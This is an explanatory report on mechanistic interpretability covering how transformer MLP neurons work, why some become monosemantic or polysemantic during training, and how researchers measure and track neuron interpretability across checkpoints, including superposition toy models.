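# How interpretable neurons form during transformer training

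## Neurons in a transformer and what makes one interpretable

An interpretable neuron is a unit in a neural network whose activity a person can explain by naming a property of the input. Some neurons in language models are active on German text and little else. Others respond to base64 strings, which encode files as text. These neurons form during training from weights that start as random numbers, and most other neurons never become as easy to describe.

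This report covers transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary of coming next. During training, the loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. After each batch of text, an optimizer, usually one called Adam, shifts every weight slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is called a training step. The loss doesn't refer to neurons or human concepts, so any interpretable structure inside the model is a by-product of learning to predict text.

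### The path of a token through the model

Most work on the insides of transformers uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Each block of the model has an attention layer, which adds information from other tokens' vectors, and an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

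An MLP layer uses one matrix to map the stream vector to a longer list of numbers, applies the activation function to each number, and uses a second matrix to map the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the list is one neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Pythia-70M, a small public model with six layers and a stream of 512 dimensions, follows this ratio, so it has 2,048 neurons per layer and 12,288 in all.

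### One neuron from input to output

A neuron in a plain MLP layer consists of an input vector u, an output vector v, usually a bias b, and the activation function f that it shares with the rest of its layer. For a stream vector x, the neuron's activation is

a = f(u·x + b)

and the neuron adds a·v to the stream. The dot product u·x measures how far x points in the direction u, which is why Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe input weights as "readers" and output weights as the "writer".

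Early transformers used ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many later models use GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). Its curve looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs near zero.

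As an example with invented numbers, suppose the stream has three dimensions, with u = (1, 0.5, −1), b = −1 and v = (0, 1, 0.5). For a token with x = (1, 2, −1), the dot product of u and x is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and adding the bias gives 2. A ReLU neuron then has an activation of 2 (GELU would give 1.95). The ReLU neuron adds 2v = (0, 2, 1) to the stream, which becomes (1, 4, 0). For another token with x = (−1, 1, 1), the neuron's input is −2.5, so a ReLU neuron adds nothing, while a GELU neuron would have an activation of about −0.016.

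Suppose the unembedding follows directly, and the vocabulary holds only "der", with unembedding vector (0, 1, 0), and "the", with (1, 0, 0). For the first token, the neuron raises the logit of "der" from 2 to 4 and leaves "the" at 1, so the probability of "der" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. If "der" comes next, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05. On the second token, the ReLU neuron's output and slope are both zero, so that token adds nothing to the gradient for any of the neuron's weights. Only text that activates a ReLU neuron can change its weights, apart from the effects of the optimizer's memory of earlier steps and any weight decay.

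Recent models mostly use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the common version, SwiGLU. With a gate vector g beside the input vector u, and without biases, the activation is

a = Swish(g·x) × (u·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

GEGLU is SwiGLU with GELU in place of Swish. The extra vector requires a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model had a held-out loss of 1.636 on a task of filling in missing text, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU model. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

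The important difference for interpretation is the activation's sign. If g = (1, 0.5, −1) and u = (0, 1, 1), then for x = (1, 2, −1) the gate input is 3 and u·x is 1, so the activation is about 2.86. For x = (2, 0, −1) the gate input is still 3, but u·x is −1, so the activation is about −2.86. The neuron adds a multiple of its output vector on the first token and subtracts it on the second. The two dot products can have four combinations of signs, and each may correspond to a different kind of text.

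Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a model with SwiGLU neurons. The neuron's output vector points towards the token "again", and both of its input vectors point away from it. When the neuron's input had a negative dot product with both input vectors, the strongest activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next token, for example after "once". Two of the other three sign combinations showed no visible pattern, and the third was associated with adverbs such as "meanwhile". The interpretable activations were much smaller than the others, so a search for the neuron's largest activations would have missed them.

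What a neuron reads is often related to what it writes. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 gated models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In the early and middle layers they found many "enrichment" neurons, which detect a direction and add more of it to the stream. Later layers tended towards "depletion" neurons, which remove the direction they detect. They also found many neurons whose gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, as if the neuron checked for it twice. The method needs only the weights, so it takes little compute, but it cannot show how often a neuron is active or on what text.

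### Why single neurons are a natural unit

The activations of a layer form a vector, which one can describe along any set of axes. The activation function is the reason to single out the axes that correspond to individual neurons.

Rotating the residual stream, together with every vector that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the function the model computes, apart from a small effect of some normalization layers. For any rotation R, a neuron that reads the stream x through the vector u receives the same input as before, because (Ru)·(Rx) = u·x. Yet every coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. There is therefore no reason to expect a feature to align with a single dimension, such as dimension 17, rather than with a direction that combines several dimensions.

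The same trick fails for neurons. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. Their outputs are 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU acts on each axis separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. Usage elsewhere is looser. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the word to a single dimension of any component, so the output of one block of the older model BERT has 768 "neurons". Those are axes of the residual stream, so the argument about activation functions does not apply to them.

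In practice, the stream's axes do differ somewhat from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 dimensions took extreme values, which should not happen if features lie in random directions. They then trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The extreme values in the stream vanished and the loss was practically the same, so special axes there were not necessary for the model's performance. By elimination, they suspected Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

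Later work on Adam fits this suspicion. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after a rotation of the whole parameter space. In a matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while plain gradient descent gave the same solution to within rounding error. Neither result shows how much of the effect in the residual stream comes from Adam. Large values on an axis also don't mean that it represents anything a person could name.

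### One feature or several

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not a single neuron represents it. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. One example in a language model is the neuron for German text in Pythia-70M. The most closely examined cases come from image models. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to a handful of curve-detecting neurons, which Cammarata and colleagues studied in two papers using seven separate lines of evidence.

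A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

People can be wrong when they judge the inputs that activate a neuron to be unrelated. The *Softmax Linear Units* paper describes an image neuron that responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. These might share some deep property nobody has noticed, but the paper's simpler explanation is that the network has grouped separate things together. A neuron can also wrongly appear monosemantic because nobody tried the other inputs that activate it. Whether a neuron counts as interpretable therefore always depends on the test used, and tests differ in how much of a neuron's behaviour they cover.

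According to the superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another, but the interference stays small as long as few features are present at once.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity, and other causes are possible. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer could have exactly as many features as neurons and still have polysemantic neurons, if the feature directions were rotated relative to the neuron axes. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that its layer represents more features than it has neurons.

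### Checkpoints

Researchers can find interpretable neurons by studying a finished model, but they can't see how those neurons formed. To see that, they need checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights saved at given training steps. A neuron keeps its place in the weight matrices throughout training, so researchers can run the same text through the model at step 1,000 and at step 100,000 and compare the neuron's activations.

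Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of study. It has 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other on a version without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same version read the data in the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. A change that takes 300 steps in the middle of training therefore shows up only as a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.

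The Allen Institute for AI released the OLMo models, also with open training data. *OLMo* (2024) lists models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, with more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) followed with OLMo-2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens in its main phase, more than ten times Pythia's total. But its first available checkpoint comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations emerges with their formal linguistic competence* (2026). Pythia reaches that point before step 500, with ten checkpoints already saved. OLMoE, from the same institute, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, the "experts", and the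 model uses only a few for any one token.

Pythia's neurons are plain GELU units and OLMo's are gated, so a difference between the two families may come from the activation function, the data or the length of training. Small models can also perform too poorly for some studies. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which tracks the order in which models acquire skills, left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters for this reason, including Pythia-70M, where researchers can follow a single neuron most easily.

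Researchers can use checkpoints saved during training to study when interpretable neurons appear and whether they form gradually or suddenly. They can also compare models with different designs to learn what makes such neurons more common. Both results depend on the test for whether a neuron is interpretable, since a different test can change when these neurons seem to appear and how many are counted.

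## How a neuron's interpretability is measured and followed through training

Researchers have several tests for whether a neuron is interpretable. They can read the text that activates it most, check whether a written explanation predicts its activations, or train a classifier to recognise a concept from the neuron's activation alone. They can also remove the neuron and measure how much worse the model's predictions get, or compute which tokens its output weights promote. A neuron often passes one of these tests and fails another.

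### Reading the text that activates a neuron

The simplest test of a neuron's interpretability is to run a large amount of text through the model, keep the passages that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. For one six-layer model, the public website Neuroscope lists the top 20 passages for each neuron, taken from the training data and 1,024 tokens long. If a neuron's 20 passages are all in German, a reader will probably call it a German neuron. *Softmax Linear Units* used human ratings of this kind to compare activation functions. Some later studies replace the reader with a statistic, such as the entropy of the tokens that activate a neuron.

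Twenty passages are a tiny sample from the very top of the neuron's range, so the reader never sees weaker responses to unrelated text.

A clear pattern can mislead even at the top of the activation range. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied dimensions of BERT's final output vector for a whole sentence, though they call them neurons. A unit could show a consistent pattern in one text collection and respond to a different concept in another, so a researcher with only one collection could give a confident but wrong description.

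The illusion also arose for linear combinations of the units' activations, which correspond to other directions in the same space. The paper attributes it to the narrow slice of possible English sentences that text collections cover, and to the geometry of BERT's vectors, which places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, so a real pattern among them may have nothing to do with the unit. The result shows that neurons need to be compared with other directions. It doesn't show that MLP neurons are no more interpretable than those directions, because the units studied here have no activation function of their own.

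*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a program can predict a neuron's activations instead of relying on a reader's impression. The program takes ten of the 20 passages that activate the neuron most strongly and finds the most activating token in each. It trims the preceding text to the shortest stretch that still gives at least half the original activation, then blanks out tokens one at a time to find which matter. Another language model proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the program keeps those that still activate the neuron strongly. It then uses the resulting token patterns to predict where the neuron will exceed half its maximum activation in the other ten passages. Because these also come from the top 20, the test doesn't cover weaker activations.

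### Scoring explanations by prediction

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the explanation and the test. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure, GPT-4 first receives five passages of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron. The activation at each token appears as a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative values set to zero. GPT-4 writes a short explanation. In a separate run, it receives only that explanation and some new text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones p:

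r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and p̄ are averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 4, 0 scores a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A prediction of 0, 4, 0, 0 correctly predicts one active token but picks the wrong one, and scores −0.33.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that it represents something people have no word for, or that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation. More capable models wrote better explanations, and humans wrote better ones than GPT-4. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out that high scores may reflect the predicting model's own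 skill at matching patterns. Comparing scores across checkpoints therefore requires using the same explaining and predicting models throughout.

Even with a high correlation, an explanation can be wrong about many inputs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron GPT-4 had explained activated on all text about the stated concept and on no other text. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the neurons affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such causal effect.

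The score also depends on the choice of test passages. The test set for each GPT-2 XL neuron mixes passages that strongly activate it with random ones, and the strongly activating ones come first. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of these neurons, on which GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages, without using the explanation, scored 0.227. Chen picked this rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score. Still, a predictor can evidently get a positive score by identifying the active passages, without any information about which tokens activate the neuron.

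Newer methods often ask a language model yes-or-no questions instead. In "detection", the model judges from an explanation whether a passage activates the unit. In "fuzzing", the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. Researchers mostly use these tests on features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary.

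A model can also score well on these tests without using the explanation. In stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen found that 91% of the activating passages had their highest activation on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanation. The runs did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. When Chen cut passages at random positions to remove the shortcut, one predicting model had a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The scores can therefore reflect the explanation, but only a comparison like this one shows how much.

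Scores for individual units are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored autoencoder features after changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explaining model or the wording of the explanation. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation score. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as often as expected by chance. If neurons behave the same way, a change in the average score between two checkpoints is more trustworthy than a change in the list of the most interpretable neurons.

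All of these methods explain what activates a unit but not the unit's effect on the model's output. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) includes a test for these effects. A language model receives a description of the continuations a neuron promotes or suppresses, then predicts the neuron's effect on each possible continuation on a scale from −10 to 10.

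### Probes on a single neuron

A probe tests for one concept, which the researcher chooses in advance. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, used probes to look for German neurons in Pythia-70M. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, fitted a logistic regression to 16,000 of these, and tested it on the remaining 4,000. Because the regression has only one input, fitting it amounts to choosing an activation threshold and deciding which side of it counts as German.

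The test result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that really are German) with recall (the share of German samples that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 2,000 German and 2,000 English samples, and a neuron flags 1,900 of the German ones and 150 of the English ones. Precision is 1,900/2,050, or about 0.93, and recall is 1,900/2,000, or 0.95. The F1 score is about 0.94.

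The natural baseline for this number is 0.67, the F1 score of a rule that flags every sample. Such a rule has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The score also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of the samples were German and the neuron flagged the same share of each language as before, its F1 score would drop to about 0.20, because most of the samples it flagged would be English. A score of 0.94 on balanced data therefore doesn't mean that the neuron almost never activates outside German text.

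The probe also doesn't measure how a neuron responds to text outside the test set. A neuron that separates German from English might respond just as strongly to Dutch or to computer code. The model also may not use the information that the probe finds. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, compared probes on BERT with experiments that modified its representations, and found that the model does not always use the information its representations encode.

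Probes on groups of neurons can also learn the task itself. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small sets of neurons in BERT. Accuracy was 0.81 with 30 randomly chosen neurons and 0.92 with 100, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 when neurons were chosen by the best selection method. A probe on one neuron has only one weight and a bias, so it has far less capacity to learn anything the neuron doesn't already encode.

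### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a neuron matters to the model's predictions by replacing the neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring how much the loss rises. Quirke and colleagues used the neuron's average activation on English text for this value. This removes any signal that the text is German but, unlike setting the activation to zero, keeps the constant part of the activation, which other components may rely on.

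A neuron can affect the model's output directly and indirectly. The direct effect comes from its output vector, which stays in the residual stream until the unembedding turns the stream into logits. The indirect effect comes through later layers, which read the stream and may respond differently because of what the neuron added. Quirke and colleagues separated the two effects with paired runs of the model on the same text.

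To measure a neuron's direct effect on loss, researchers ran the model normally and saved the activations of every later layer. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated, but inserted the saved activations into the later layers. Those layers behaved as if the neuron were intact, so any rise in loss came from the direct path. To measure the indirect effect, they saved the later activations from a run with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact. The two effects may not add up to the total because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

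A rise in loss shows that the neuron matters on the test text, but not which concept it represents. The rise may also be small for a perfectly interpretable neuron if other neurons encode the same information.

The average effect of ablating a neuron can also hide large effects on some tokens. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 1.0 on a tenth of the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest. The average rise is only 0.01, but on a dataset made up entirely of the first group, it would be 1.0. An informal forum note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, warns that the choice of dataset can create misleading results of this kind. Quirke and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They had selected three-token German sequences on which the ablation had a large indirect effect, so they made no claim about such sequences in general.

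### Vocabulary projection and kurtosis

Vocabulary projection uses a neuron's output weights and requires no text. It multiplies the neuron's output vector v by the unembedding matrix U to get z = vU, a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes tokens with large positive numbers and suppresses tokens with large negative numbers. The neuron in the first section's worked example, with v = (0, 1, 0.5), has a value of 1 for "der" and 0 for "the".

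A person can read the tokens at the top of the list, but a study of thousands of neurons needs a single number for each. Avrahamy and colleagues use vocabulary kurtosis, which measures how far the list is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean of the list and σ its standard deviation. The fourth power weights extreme values very heavily, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a neuron that gives ten tokens a value of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 995, while one that gives half the tokens a value of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of −2.

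Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on neurons that Hong and colleagues had already linked to specific concepts, comparing them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B.

The association is strong, but high kurtosis is not a reliable sign of a concept neuron. If one neuron in a hundred were a concept neuron, about half of the concept neurons would lie above the 90th percentile for kurtosis, but they would make up only about 5% of the neurons there. The comparison is also partly circular, because the concept neurons show clear patterns in the same vocabulary projections used to calculate kurtosis. Ablation provides some independent support, since it made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts.

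Kurtosis tends to be higher for neurons that affect few tokens. A neuron that slightly raised the logits of thousands of German tokens could have low kurtosis and still be easy to explain. Quirke and colleagues handled that case by averaging a neuron's projection over 188 frequent German tokens and comparing the result with the average over 188 frequent English ones. Kurtosis can also be misleadingly high because of "glitch tokens", which appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them properly and can have extremely long vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore excluded known glitch tokens when they searched for directions with high kurtosis. Projection is less informative where the residual stream isn't well aligned with the unembedding, as in the early layers of some models.

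### Why a score needs a random baseline

A network with random weights can contain neurons that look interpretable. Before training, every token has its own random embedding, and a neuron's random input vector is closer to some embeddings than to others, so its highest activations tend to fall on the same few tokens. A reader might reasonably describe such a neuron as one for the word "river", although the model has learned nothing. German and English text also contain different tokens, so an untrained neuron may separate the two languages better than chance.

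This problem occurs in practice. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues in which the usual metrics gave good scores to sparse autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights. In a separate test, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 examples that fitted a description and 40 that didn't, and counted the description as faithful if the first set activated the neuron significantly more than the second. Their random baseline passed between 17% and 25% of the time, even though they set the significance threshold at 5%. Their own method passed between 46% and 71% of the time, which is much better than the baseline but not impressive in itself.

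For a study of training, the best baseline is usually the checkpoint from step 0. It has the same architecture and can process the same text, so any difference in score between it and a later checkpoint comes from training. Vocabulary kurtosis suits this comparison because it is near zero at initialization. However, comparing with step 0 doesn't reveal every shortcut. If the top passages always come first in the test set, a rule that ignores the explanation may score well at every checkpoint, so Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside each score.

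### Following a neuron between checkpoints

A neuron keeps its index throughout a training run, such as neuron 669 in layer 3, but the index doesn't indicate its function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, wouldn't change what the layer computes. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore learn similar neurons at different positions, and the signs of their activations can differ too. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) describes an older recurrent network with a "sentiment neuron" that distinguishes positive from negative reviews. A retrained copy also had one, but its activations had the opposite sign. To compare runs, researchers must match neurons by what they do, for example by correlating their activations on the same text. Crosscoders avoid matching single neurons by learning one shared dictionary of features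 for several models or checkpoints.

A neuron keeps the same index throughout training, but its function can change. Researchers can take an explanation of the neuron in the final model and apply it to every checkpoint, which measures how closely the neuron resembles its final form. Or they can write a new explanation at each checkpoint, which measures whether the neuron has any interpretable function at that point. A neuron that responded to French early on and to legal text later would score low at first with the final explanation, but high throughout with new explanations.

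Plotting a score by checkpoint number can make a steady rise look like a long wait followed by a jump, because checkpoints can be unevenly spaced in training steps. Counting the initial state as checkpoint 0, Pythia's checkpoint 10 is step 512, checkpoint 11 is step 1,000 and checkpoint 12 is step 2,000. A score that rises by the same amount at every step, from 0 at the start to 1 at step 4,000, would be 0.03 at checkpoint 8 and only 0.13 at checkpoint 10. It would then climb to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 over the next four checkpoints.

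Plotting by training step doesn't fully solve the problem, since the same rise would fill less than 3% of an axis that runs to step 143,000. To support a claim that a neuron formed suddenly, a paper therefore has to give the step numbers and include enough checkpoints within the supposed jump. Quirke and colleagues date events in Pythia-70M by checkpoint number, so readers have to convert these to training steps before judging how fast anything happened.

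Which neurons researchers follow affects the result just as much. If they pick the most interpretable neurons in the finished model and trace them backwards, every neuron in the sample ends with a high score, so the average will almost certainly rise over training. The sample also leaves out neurons that became interpretable and then stopped being so. Quirke and colleagues avoided this by keeping every neuron that had an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, which gave them 229 German neurons. Most of the early ones were accurate for only a short time, and a search of the final model would have missed them.

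Selecting neurons by their best score also introduces a bias. Scoring every neuron in Pythia-70M at every checkpoint gives almost 1.9 million scores, and some of the highest will be partly due to luck. Those scores will tend to fall at the next checkpoint even if the neurons haven't changed. With 4,000 independent test samples, luck should move an F1 score near 0.85 by a few hundredths at most, so it can't account for a large drop. Researchers can avoid both biases by scoring every neuron, or a random sample chosen beforehand, at every checkpoint and reporting the whole distribution.

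## Why neurons come to respond to several things

A neuron can become interpretable only if training leaves it with one feature or a few related ones. There are two main explanations for why this often doesn't happen, and both can be true of the same network. According to the superposition account, sharing neurons lowers the loss because there are more useful features than neurons. The other explanation is that two features can start out on the same neuron by chance, and training never separates them.

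### Superposition in a toy model

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues built for *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list. The features are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly what there is to represent. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model computes

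h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space, and b is a vector of biases. The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the model keeps as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and drops the rest, as principal component analysis would. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on sparsity. In one experiment, 20 features of steadily falling importance had to fit into five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model gave the top five a dimension each and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

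The reason is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. Setting W = (1, 0) keeps the first feature and drops the second, while W = (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. The outputs are also correct when only the second feature is active. Errors arise only when both are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5.

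Suppose both features have an importance of 1, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If the model drops the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the pair with biases of zero, the expected loss is p²/3. When the features are always active, the loss is 0.083 for dropping one and 0.333 for storing the pair. When each is active a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.031 for dropping one and 0.003 for storing the pair.

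Importance matters too. With p = 0.1 and the first feature's importance fixed at 1, the same arithmetic gives three outcomes for the second feature:

- Below an importance of about 0.06, dropping it costs least.
- Between 0.06 and 17.5, sharing costs least.
- Above 17.5, it gets the dimension to itself, and the model drops the first feature.

When p = 0.5, the range for sharing shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.5. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of importance and sparsity and found the same three outcomes, with abrupt boundaries between them.

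To measure how much room each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a dropped feature scores 0. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 (three features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions) and 2/5 (five arranged as a pentagon). The paper warns that these shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model.

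The scores also changed abruptly during training. In one model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the loss dropped suddenly as some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. Another model, with three dimensions and six features in two correlated groups of three, learned in distinct stages, first finding a solution like principal component analysis and later a better nonlinear one. These are single cases, and the paper leaves open whether superposition usually appears early or late in training.

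### From dimensions to neurons

The compressed layer in that model has no activation function, so its axes aren't neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second version with h = ReLU(Wx), in which many features aligned with single neurons. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 models with ten features and five neurons and displayed the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic, and some models contained both kinds.

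The hidden ReLU in the second version does nothing useful for the task. When the researchers allowed biases in the hidden layer, the model learned only positive ones, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. A third version was trained to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature if none are shared, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network could still handle several features with shared neurons, so superposition can support simple computation as well as storage.

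It's unclear how far these results extend to real networks, as the paper points out. One difference is that the original experiments used unlimited fresh data, so the model could never overfit (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*).

### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

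Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

which is the same quantity as Elhage and colleagues' dimensionality, written differently. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed the number of neurons.

At the lowest loss, every feature that shares capacity gains equally from a little more of it. Otherwise, moving capacity to the feature that gains more would lower the loss. Some features are so important that, even at full capacity, they would still gain more from extra capacity than the sharing features do, so they get a capacity of 1. Others would gain less even from their first bit of capacity, so they get none. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each extra bit of capacity is worth more than the last, every feature ends up with a capacity of either 0 or 1.

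Scherlis and colleagues calculated the optimum exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs. The network has to learn y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Interference appears as a response to the product of two features, which the correct answer doesn't contain. A feature shares capacity when

2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

Here λ is a threshold that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons, and k is the kurtosis of the inputs, this time without subtracting 3. A normal distribution has k = 3, which makes the two limits equal, so the network represents each feature fully or not at all. If a feature is zero 90% of the time and normally distributed otherwise, k is 30, and features share capacity when their importance lies between about 0.07λ and λ.

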